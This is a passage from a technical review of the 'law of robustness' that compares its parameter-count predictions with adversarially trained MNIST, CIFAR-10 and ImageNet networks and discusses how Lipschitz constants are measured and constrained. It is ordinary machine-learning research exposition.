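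Computation isn't the obstacle in the law of robustness, because the sum of bumps described earlier fits any labels smoothly when the training points are far apart, and writing it down requires no search. In the task with the secret key, a learner can use the same construction to protect all its training examples and still do no better than guessing on new ones. The hardness theorems, unlike the law, are therefore about robust test error.

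### Do photographs resemble these tasks?

Bubeck and colleagues say the most important question for their thesis is whether their result extends to natural distributions. They add that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images would look like. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the cryptographic tasks as artificial. In most of these tasks, the designer hides the label behind a function that looks random, then deliberately adds a clue to the label that small perturbations can destroy.

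Prach and Lampert found faint but useful features in CIFAR-10, which suggests that photographs have something in common with this design. But in the constructed tasks, an efficient learner does no better than chance once the attacker has erased the clue, however much data it has. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is far above chance and rises with more data. So robust classification of photographs isn't hard in this extreme sense, though eliminating the remaining errors might be.

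People's ability to classify images robustly doesn't show that an algorithm can quickly learn to do so from labelled images, because evolution may have done much of the search for a robust classifier.

Degwekar and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism, which they call a win-win result. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists for some task, but a single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner. When the attack is applied to inputs from both classes, the altered inputs of the two classes must still differ, because the robust classifier can tell them apart, but no efficient learner can. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function, provided both can be sampled efficiently. So either we can learn a robust classifier efficiently, or the task provides a new basis for encryption. They would be very surprised if image classification provided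 one, and suggest that for natural tasks the right algorithm exists but nobody has found it yet.

The argument depends on it being surprising that a hard task would yield a one-way function, but most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so this result would contradict nothing. Degwekar and colleagues also caution that their definition of hardness is strong, because one attack, fixed in advance, has to work against every learner. In practice, attackers tailor their changes to the network they are attacking. If every network we can feasibly train has its own weaknesses, robust learning could be infeasible in a way that yields no cryptography.

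## Do adversarially trained networks show the predicted sizes?

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with one set of experiments, the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. They call the comparison highly speculative, but used the same reasoning to suggest that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Since then, researchers have trained much larger robust networks on much more data, so we can check both the comparison and the ImageNet estimate against newer results.

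### The jump at 200,000 parameters

Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network, which scans the image with a few filters and passes their outputs to a layer of hidden units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden units, and trained each network against ℓ∞ attacks with r = 0.3. Almost all the parameters are in the connections between the filters and the hidden units. Two pooling steps shrink the 28 by 28 image to 7 by 7, so at four times the original width, 7 · 7 · 16 = 784 filter outputs feed into 256 hidden units.

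| Width | Filters in the two layers | Hidden units | Weights into the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 64 | 12,544 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 128 | 50,176 |
| 4 | 8 and 16 | 256 | 200,704 |
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 512 | 802,816 |
| 16 | 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 3,211,264 |

Bubeck and Sellke read from the published plot that accuracy on attacked test images jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reaches about 95% at around 3 million. They assumed an effective dimension d between 15 and 150, so with n = 60,000 training images, the predicted size nd is between 900,000 and 9 million parameters, which they round to 1 to 10 million. They conclude that the law is "far from perfect" but much more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which by their estimate gives on the order of 10,000 parameters.

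The classical rule does better than this suggests. The jump occurs at about 3.3 times n, which is 60,000, and the law's lowest prediction is 4.5 times the size at the jump, so the rule and the law miss the jump by similar factors. The law looks better if we take 3 million as the relevant size, but the accuracy at that size depends on the attack. The widest network in the table has the same design as the main MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy fell to 89.3% under their strongest attack. Each doubling of the width also roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the experiment locates the jump only to within about a factor of four.

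### What the law and the experiment measure

The prediction of 1 to 10 million is nd alone, but the law's full requirement is (ε/σ)²·nd/L². Bubeck and Sellke suggest taking MNIST's noise level to be good models' error rate on new images, a couple of percent. If we treat this as 2% of labels flipped at random, a perfect fit needs only about 8% of nd/L², as calculated earlier. At L = 1, the predicted range drops to between 70,000 and 700,000. This range contains the observed jump, but its lower end is close to the classical 60,000. Allowing L = 3 would divide the range by another nine.

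The dimension is also a guess. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put MNIST's dimension slightly above 10, which makes nd a little over 600,000. Counting all 784 pixels makes nd 47 million. Because d, σ and L can vary this much, a prediction could match almost any plausible result.

The law concerns the error on the training images and the Lipschitz constant L, but the plot shows accuracy under attack on test images. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a low robust test error implies both a low training error and a small L. However, a network with a low robust test error can still have a large L, because it can be very steep in regions that no attack within the radius reaches. Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss on the attacked training images, which is closer to what the law describes, and found that it falls as the network grows. But they trained with cross-entropy and did not measure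 L.

Another difference is that the law uses Euclidean distance and the experiment uses ℓ∞. An attacker who can change every MNIST pixel by 0.3 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 0.3 · √784 = 8.4. But a network that resists all such attacks is guaranteed to resist arbitrary Euclidean changes only up to 0.3, because a longer change could alter a single pixel by more than 0.3. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under Euclidean attacks of length 4.5. Schott, Rauber and colleagues disputed this in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), reporting that the network was highly susceptible to Euclidean changes and concluding that MNIST was "far from being solved in terms of adversarial robustness."

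The choice of distance could change the required size a great deal. Suppose every pixel is exactly black (0) or white (1). Before classifying an image, we could pass each pixel value x through the ramp

min( 1, max( 0, (x − 0.3)/0.4 ) ).

A black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 becomes 0 again, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 becomes 1 again. The ramp undoes the whole attack with only a handful of parameters, because every pixel uses the same ones. Any small network that classifies the clean images correctly would therefore become robust at r = 0.3, and its Euclidean Lipschitz constant would grow by a factor of up to 2.5. MNIST digits have some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, so the ramp would not work perfectly, but Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer helped considerably on MNIST.

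### Why the smallest networks failed

The smallest networks had 10% accuracy because, under adversarial training, they gave every image the same class, and with ten digits any constant answer is right about 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues attribute this collapse to a lack of capacity, which forces the network to sacrifice accuracy to gain any robustness.

Another possibility is that a small robust network exists but adversarial training fails to find it. A network that gives each digit a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. A network that has begun to recognise digits but is still fragile may have a higher loss, since an attack that lowers the probability of the right digit to 1% raises the loss on that image to 4.6. Early in training, the constant output can therefore have the lower loss under attack,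 and a small network may get stuck there.

One way to test this is to start with weak attacks and strengthen them gradually. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) reports MNIST experiments that raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first 20 passes through the data. The training method minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the error under attack. Even the narrowest network learned well, with a robust error of at most 6.51%, compared with 4.79% for a network eight times as wide and 5.27% for one sixteen times as wide. Accuracy doesn't jump suddenly as width increases, but the training method differs from that of Mądry and colleagues, and the radius is only a third of their r = 0.3. The results therefore don't show whether the smallest networks could avoid the collapse at the larger radius.

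The jump at 200,000 parameters is thus good evidence that these networks, trained this way, need a certain size, but it is weak evidence for the law. The law covers every network the architecture can represent, and the collapse may be a failure of training.

### The prediction for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke based their ImageNet estimate on 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. They assumed that the effective dimension was around 2,000, a couple of orders of magnitude smaller, and so predicted that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks trained robustly on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they suggested that robust models for ImageNet might be missing only because current networks were too small.

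The same paper cites a study that estimates ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40 and MNIST's at slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke chose a range for MNIST that starts close to the study's estimate, but their value for ImageNet is about 50 times the study's. With d = 40, nd is 560 million, which is within the size range of networks that already existed.

The standard robustness tests use ImageNet-1K, a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives its size as about 1.28 million training images, a tenth of the figure in the prediction. The table shows nd for both image counts.

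| Dimension d | 1.28 million images | 14 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (published estimate) | 51 million | 560 million |
| 2,000 (assumed in the prediction) | 2.6 billion | 28 billion |
| 200,000 (all pixel values) | 256 billion | 2.8 trillion |

Bubeck and Sellke anticipate the objection that their dimension is too high by pointing out that the scale of the data matters as well as the number of directions in which it varies. If images have typical length 1 and form clusters of radius r′, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies less within each cluster. For isoperimetry, the dimension then behaves like d/r′² instead of d. With d = 40 and r′ = 0.1, it would be 4,000, and the prediction for 14 million images would be 56 billion parameters.

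This reply is correct for a fixed L, but it doesn't raise the number of parameters that a smooth fit needs. Two points in a cluster of radius 0.1 are at most 0.2 apart. A function with L = 1 can change by at most 0.2 over that distance, so it can't output +1 at one point and −1 at the other, however many parameters it has. Fitting such labels takes an L of at least 10. With L = 10, the requirement is

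14 million · 4,000 / 10² = 560 million,

the same as before. In general, making the clusters smaller raises the dimension by 1/r′² but also raises the smallest possible L² by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. The prediction of tens of billions therefore depends on ImageNet images varying in thousands of directions, and not on how tightly they cluster.

Estimates of effective dimension are uncertain, and Bubeck and Sellke question their accuracy for this purpose. An estimate based on distances between images might miss many directions in which photographs vary slightly. If it does, the number of parameters required could be well above 560 million.

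### Larger networks on CIFAR-10

Most researchers now measure robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Below, robust accuracy means accuracy under these attacks.

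CIFAR-10 is a useful test of the law because its training set is small. With 50,000 images, nd is 1.4 million if we use the earlier effective dimension of 28, and 154 million if we count all 3,072 pixel values as dimensions. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained a network with 267 million parameters, well above what the law requires in either case. The network was a WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers widened by a factor of 16. Croce and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 57.14%.

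The result is consistent with the law, which gives a size that is necessary but not sufficient. But it shows that this network was not fragile for the reason Bubeck and Sellke suggested for ImageNet. With additional training images, the same architecture reached 65.87%. A later version reached 70.69% after training on 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which turns noise into pictures step by step. That version also used improved training methods, so the data may not account for the whole increase.

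More data made the network more robust even though it raised nd. With 50 million images and d = 28, nd is 1.4 billion, about five times the number of parameters. The law implies that the network is too small to fit noisy labels on all these images smoothly. But it only has to learn patterns that also hold for new images, and more examples help with that.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated the balance between size and data systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and also varied the quality of the images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack on test images:

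loss = a/p^α + b/n^β + E.

A larger network can reduce the first term, and more data can reduce the second. E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. Better synthetic images lower both b and E.

The formula gives the best way to divide a given amount of computation between a larger network and more images. With the best images, the optimal p grows as the 0.48 power of computation and the optimal n as the 0.52 power. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. The optimal p thus grows nearly in proportion to n, as nd/L² does, but this is weak support for the law. Bartoldson and colleagues note that language models follow nearly the same rule, and their training doesn't involve attacks.

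They also found from their formula that the best earlier network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images, using the same computation as the 267-million-parameter network. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. At least in this range, a smaller network can be more robust if it is trained on more data. According to the formula, a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

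Their best network, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71%. It has roughly 365 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images (counting repeats), including 300 million distinct synthetic images. With n = 300 million and d = 28, nd is 8.4 billion, 23 times the network's parameter count. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks ever trained is therefore far smaller than the law requires for fitting noise smoothly.

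This result remains hard to beat. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) reached 72.03% with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with each other. They trained the network, which has about 85 million parameters, on 50 million synthetic images. Their addition to the training method makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of a diffusion model. Without it, the network reached 71.31%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024. Bunzel lists one at 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues put the same network at 73.10%.

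### A predicted limit of 90%

According to the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited parameters and perfect synthetic data. They estimate that reaching that accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. These estimates are long extrapolations from networks with at most 316 million parameters, and a better architecture or training method could change them.

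They also looked into why 100% accuracy might be impossible. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. The correct label no longer seemed to fit 727 of them, which had become ambiguous or appeared to show something else. If people correctly classify the 7,371 altered images that didn't fool the network, their average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

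The study was small, and its attack targeted the network, so people might be less accurate against an attack designed for them. Still, some images seem to lose their true class at this radius, which violates the condition on adversarial examples given at the start. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. When an image no longer shows its labelled class, a network of any size could give the expected answer only by luck.

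The earlier measurements of the gap between classes don't rule this out. Those CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than 2r apart, so a classifier exists that keeps each image's label under any change of size up to r. But this separation doesn't guarantee that every altered photograph still looks like its original class, so the classifier could label a picture "horse" when it now looks like a dog.

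### Larger networks on ImageNet

In an early study of network size on ImageNet, Xie and Yuille (2020) trained networks with up to 638 layers and found that robust accuracy kept improving at depths where ordinary accuracy barely changed. But *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) points out that they used targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network predicts one particular wrong class. The attacks in current tests succeed with any wrong class and are harder to defend against, so we can't compare Xie and Yuille's accuracies directly with later ones.

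Several groups have since trained networks of different sizes from the same family. Croce and colleagues list four versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, all from one paper.

| ConvNeXt version | Approximate parameters | Robust accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 29 million | 49.46% |
| Small | 50 million | 52.42% |
| Base | 89 million | 56.14% |
| Large | 198 million | 57.70% |

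Robust accuracy rises with size, without a sudden jump like the one on MNIST. The top entry in the list, a Swin-L vision transformer with about 200 million parameters, reaches 59.68%.

Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with 1 billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web, and then on ImageNet-1K. To reduce the computation needed, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, and used full-size images and stronger attacks only at the end. The network reached 71.0%, which was 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. The RobustBench table that has Swin-L at the top does not include this network.

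The network has 1 billion parameters, which is more than the 560 million that the law gives for d = 40 and 14 million images, but only a tenth of the lowest figure in Bubeck and Sellke's prediction. Whether this network refutes the prediction depends partly on what counts as a good robust model, which they did not define. It classifies 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, so attacks of this size still lower its accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. Closing this gap could therefore take 10 billion parameters or more.

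However, how this network reached 71.0% doesn't fit the reasoning behind the prediction. Going from 1.28 million training images to 1.3 billion raises nd about a thousandfold, to 52 billion even for d = 40. But the network is only about five times the size of the largest previous networks, which had about 200 million parameters. If robustness depended on having enough parameters to fit all the training data smoothly, this network should have been further from the goal than its predecessors.

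More recent work has mostly improved the training of smaller networks. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 56.42% with a ConvNeXt-Base that had first learned general image features without labels. They added 4 million synthetic images and the feature matching they had used on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) still used ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L as its strongest robust networks.

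### Parameters, data and computation

Comparing the best networks from different years doesn't show what made them better, because size, data, computation and training method usually changed together. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, for example, the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the other three main networks and a different optimiser, so the difference in robustness is not due to architecture alone. The table lists comparisons that keep more conditions fixed, with figures from Croce and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues.

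| Dataset and network | What changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet with extra images | 37 million to 267 million parameters | 62.76% to 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Extra images added | 57.14% to 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 with 1 million synthetic images | Training twice as long | 63.35% to 63.96% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million to 20 million synthetic images, and training three times as long | 63.96% to 67.31% |
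| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Base | 4 million synthetic images added | 49.40% to 54.34% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer trained on web images | About 630 million to 1 billion parameters | 69.8% to 71.0% |

Size has a clear effect. On CIFAR-10, a sevenfold increase adds 3.1 percentage points. In the ConvNeXt family, a similar increase adds 8.2 points on ImageNet, although the versions may differ slightly in training. For the last row, Wang and colleagues trained both networks on the same images with the same schedule. The larger network scored 1.2 points higher, so this last increase in size can explain only a small part of their 11.4-point improvement.

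The effect of data is at least as large. Extra images added 8.7 points to a network that already had more parameters than the law requires for CIFAR-10, and 4 million synthetic images added 4.9 points on ImageNet. Doubling the training time on a fixed set of 1 million synthetic images added only 0.6 points, so the extra computation probably accounts for little of the fourth row's 3.4-point gain.

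The amount of computation can matter even less than these figures suggest if people use it differently. Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-1K with 75% less computation by shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels across for most of the training. Robust accuracy, measured with a simpler attack, fell only from 54.5% to 52.5%. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best published results exactly, which suggests that small details of the setup affect the outcome.

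In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, adding training images eventually stops helping a network of fixed size, because the term a/p^α remains. The diminishing gains from generated images in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, described earlier, fit this pattern. Larger networks therefore become necessary as the dataset grows, but these results show no sign of a threshold at nd.

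### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Long adversarial training can make a network less robust on new images, an effect known as robust overfitting. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the training loss keeps falling and accuracy on unaltered images stays stable, but robust accuracy on test images gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to the effect in 2020. Early stopping is a simple remedy. After each pass through the training data, researchers attack a set of held-out images, and at the end they keep the version of the network that classified the attacked images most accurately.

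Early stopping alone made plain adversarial training competitive with more elaborate methods. Croce and colleagues list the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues at 53.42%, slightly above the original TRADES network's 53.08%, although the Rice network is also wider.

The law doesn't require a large model if training stops at the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke regard the experiments of Rice and colleagues as confirmation that stopping there avoids the law's size requirement.

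The experiments support the general idea that fitting the training set too closely can harm robustness, but they don't test this explanation. Early stopping selects the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, which may not be the version whose training error equals the noise level. An improvement in robust accuracy also doesn't show that L is smaller, or that a small network with early stopping can match a large one without it.

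It is also unclear what the noise would be. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so a network can have a high error under attack long before it starts to memorise them. The attacks may add a different kind of noise. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training, like those in their test, can produce images that no longer fit their labels. A network that fits these images has to learn wrong answers. But each change the attack makes depends on the current network, and the proof of the law assumes that the noise is independent of the model, so it doesn't cover this case.

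Training on more data is another way to avoid overfitting. Huang and colleagues consider large sets of synthetic images arguably the most effective remedy so far. In the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their formula, the networks saw almost every image only once. A network can lower its loss on new images only by learning patterns they share with earlier ones, so it has little opportunity to memorise the noise in individual labels.

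## Does the Lipschitz constant fall as networks grow?

The law of robustness sets a lower limit on a network's Lipschitz constant L, and this limit falls as 1/√p as the number of parameters p grows. Trained networks may have an L far above the limit, so a large measured L doesn't contradict the law. Measurements can show whether L falls as networks grow, and whether it falls as fast as the limit. These measurements test the law more directly than robust accuracy does, because the law is about L.

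### Why L is hard to measure

A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient stays fixed until some neuron switches. L is the length of the longest gradient on any piece. A network with 100 neurons can have up to 2^100 on-off combinations, which is far too many to check. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

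With three layers, even roughly approximating the Lipschitz constant L is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. Suppose a two-layer network g outputs 0 at the origin, and we pass its output through one more ReLU. If g is never positive, the result is 0 everywhere, so L is 0. Otherwise the result is 0 at the origin and positive somewhere else, so L is positive. Deciding whether g is ever positive is NP-hard, and even an estimate of L that is only correct to within a factor of a million would decide it.

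Researchers therefore compute an upper and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the upper bound, they multiply together the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch an input. The product is an upper bound because a ReLU never increases distances. For the lower bound, they compute the length of the gradient at many inputs and take the largest.

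The two bounds can be far apart. The function

1,000·max(0, x) − 1,000·max(0, x − 0.001),

which appeared earlier, climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001, so its L is 1,000. The first layer has weights (1, 1) and norm √2. The second has weights (1,000, −1,000) and norm 1,000√2. The upper bound is therefore 2,000. If the training inputs are −1 and 1, the gradient is zero at both, and the lower bound is 0.

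The upper bound gets worse as the function gets more complicated. Take a zigzag made from 100 neurons,

max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) − …,

whose slope alternates between 1 and −1. Its L is 1, but the product of its norms is about 199.

In deep networks, the product of the layers' norms also does not account for the directions in which layers stretch. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 1, so the upper bound is 1, but together they shrink both coordinates to a tenth. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised network in which each layer stretches strongly in only one random direction. The product is then too large by a factor of at least π for each activation layer, or about 100 in total for a network with five linear layers.

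In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found a far wider gap in practice between the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was around 10^27 even before training.

They argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true constant, at least near the data. For a small network with two inputs, the longest gradient at the 45 training points was 136. A search over a million points covering the whole input region found 144, while the product of norms was 389. For a ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the longest gradients and tested the midpoints between them, where gradients were less than twice as long as at the images. But in high dimensions no such search can rule out a narrow spike like the one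 in the first example, and the law concerns the steepest slope anywhere.

### L rises with width, then falls

Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with correct labels, to see how L depends on size. The table gives the largest gradient norm over the training images for one run at each width. The last column gives values of a 1/√p curve scaled to match the measurement at width 20.

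| Width | Parameters | Longest gradient | 1/√p curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 675 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 486 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 342 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 115 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 86 |

The gradient increases with width and then decreases, turning near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can first fit the whole training set. Here the threshold should be at about n = 50,000 parameters, between widths 11 and 12. Until a network reaches that size, it uses extra parameters to fit more examples, which makes it steeper. After that, extra parameters give it more ways to fit the whole set smoothly. Test loss often follows the same pattern, which researchers call double descent.

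The increase at small widths doesn't conflict with the law, which applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. A network too small to fit the data that closely can be arbitrarily smooth.

Beyond the peak, the measured gradient falls faster than 1/√p near the threshold and more slowly further away. From width 10 to width 20, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 3.9, so the law's limit roughly halves, but the gradient falls by a factor of 4.4. From width 20 to width 40, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 4.0, but the gradient falls by a factor of only 1.6.

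The scale of the scores complicates this comparison. Cross-entropy rewards ever larger scores, so a network with half the L might just have scores half as large and be no more robust. Squared error mostly avoids this problem because it gives the scores fixed targets. Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall with squared error on MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset with 40 numbers per example. Von Berg and colleagues found that class stability, which doesn't depend on scale, also improved with width.

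Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same pattern in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. Their main measure is the root mean square of the gradient over the training images, which is a weaker test of the law than the longest gradient. For the convolutional networks and ResNets, they also computed the product of layer norms, which also peaked near the threshold and then fell. So an upper bound on L and an average slope both fall, but we can't infer from either how fast L itself falls.

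### Noisy labels

The law assumes noisy labels, so the most relevant experiments are those that add label noise. Khromov and Singh reassigned between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained networks of widths 5 to 40 on each version. At every noise level, the longest gradient rose and then fell as width increased, and the largest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did. The peak moved to larger networks as noise increased, as one would expect if memorising noise takes more parameters.

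As label noise increased in a network of fixed size, the gradient also grew at first, while the network could memorise the wrong labels, and then shrank once there were too many. A simple case explains why it shrank. If the labels are coin flips and the network can't memorise them, its best answer under squared error is 0 for every input, and this constant function has L = 0.

Gamba and colleagues used up to 20% random labels and again found a peak followed by a decline. At 20%, the threshold was width 14 for their convolutional networks and width 5 for their ResNets.

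These results agree with the law's main qualitative prediction, but neither study reports how closely the decline with noisy labels matches 1/√p. Of the two earlier experiments with coin-flip labels, the 2020 experiment roughly matched the predicted curve and Shmalo's did not.

### Why training finds smoother functions

The law can't explain why networks become smoother past the threshold, since it only limits how smooth they can be. Gamba and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a network's output depends on its weights. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Let u be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the result, Wx. The gradient with respect to the weights W then has length |u|·|x|, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most ‖W‖·|u|, where ‖W‖ is the layer's norm. So

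input gradient ≤ (‖W‖ / |x|) · weight gradient.

If small changes to the weights hardly affect the output, small changes to the input can't affect it much either, unless the weight norm ‖W‖ is large. Training in discrete, noisy steps tends to settle where the loss is not very sensitive to the weights. Gamba and colleagues measured this sensitivity through the curvature of the loss and found that it also peaked near the interpolation threshold and then declined.

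The distance the weights moved from their random starting values followed a related pattern. For almost all layers, it was largest near the threshold. Larger networks fit the training set in fewer passes and need smaller changes to their weights. This supports the idea that they stay closer to the simple, nearly flat functions they start from, but it is only a correlation, and a different optimiser or different starting weights could change the pattern.

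### Depth, training time and data

Adding parameters through depth had the opposite effect in Khromov and Singh's experiments. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons. From two layers on, the longest gradient grew roughly as the square of the number of layers. Going from two to five layers raised the number of parameters from 7,296 to 19,584 and made the longest gradient about six times as long. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't predict L, even for networks trained on the same data with the same settings.

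Before training, deeper networks were flatter than shallower ones. Measuring L only at the random starting weights would thus have given the wrong trend.

L also grows during training. The longest gradient grew by a factor of 63 in a network with 256 hidden neurons and by a factor of 40 in one with 65,536. After an initial phase, the smaller network became about 1.4 times as steep when its training time was doubled. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed similar growth late in training. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, made L much larger, while weight decay and dropout reduced it.

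The measured rate at which L falls with width also depends partly on when training stops. Gamba and colleagues found that L keeps climbing in networks near the interpolation threshold, but nearly levels off in larger ones once they fit the training set. Longer training can therefore raise the peak and steepen the decline after it.

The law also predicts that the limit on L grows as √n if the network stays the same size. Khromov and Singh trained the 256-neuron network on between 100 and 4,000 MNIST1D examples, and the longest gradient grew roughly as n^0.37, a factor of 3.9 over this range, compared with 6.3 for √n. The labels were clean, so the law didn't require any growth.

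### Building networks with L fixed at 1

One can design a network whose L cannot exceed 1, instead of measuring L after training. In principle this constraint need not reduce accuracy, because if two classes are 2γ apart, γ times the score f\* from earlier has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and the right sign on both classes. Such a network also provides a certificate without extra computation, since the absolute value of its score at an input is a certified radius.

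The simplest design limits each layer's norm to 1. Huster and colleagues found in 2018 that this restricts networks more than necessary. The function |x| has L = 1, and a network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the norms of the two layers multiply to 2. They prove that no ReLU network of any depth can compute |x| with a smaller product, if layer norms measure stretching in ℓ∞ distance. Their argument tracks how much the slope changes along a line. By the same argument, the product for the zigzag with 100 neurons must be at least 100, although L is still 1. Penalising the product during training therefore also penalises changes in slope, even in functions that are never steep.

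An experiment on MNIST tested this with a two-layer network of 500 hidden neurons. A moderate penalty on the product enlarged the certified radii, but a stronger one reduced accuracy and eventually stopped helping. Extra layers brought little improvement. Results on training and test images were similar, so the networks were underfitting.

Huster and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the available methods for bounding L, not smooth classifiers themselves. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at a Euclidean distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Some function could therefore certify those images at a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the usual test radius of 36/255.

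A method that treats two layers together gave better results on MNIST. It searches for the combination of active neurons that would produce the longest gradient. For |x| it gives exactly 1. But the search includes combinations that never occur, and for the zigzag the method still gives 100.

### Layers that preserve distance

Newer designs avoid most of this waste by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. Orthogonal layers therefore can't combine to shrink their input, unlike the two layers in the earlier example, which together shrank everything to a tenth though each had norm 1.

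The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. A ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which discards differences between inputs and can make the network much flatter than its bound. The absolute value discards less because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Such designs come closer to what Huster and colleagues hoped for, a family of networks that have tight bounds and can represent any function with a given L. The 1-Lipschitz residual networks described earlier have this property in theory.

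Keeping matrices orthogonal during training is expensive, because an ordinary training step destroys the property. Earlier methods recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply the current matrix by a small rotation, which they compute approximately. In two dimensions, a rotation by a small angle a is roughly

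1 − a²/2 and a in the first column, −a and 1 − a²/2 in the second.

This changes lengths by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8, which is an error of one part in ten million for a = 0.03. The errors add up over many steps, so once per pass through the data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Convolutions are a further difficulty. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Instead of using ordinary convolutions, their network therefore shifts a small share of its features by one position in each direction and combines the results with orthogonal matrices. It also leaves out attention layers, which are not Lipschitz in general.

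### Certified accuracy in larger networks

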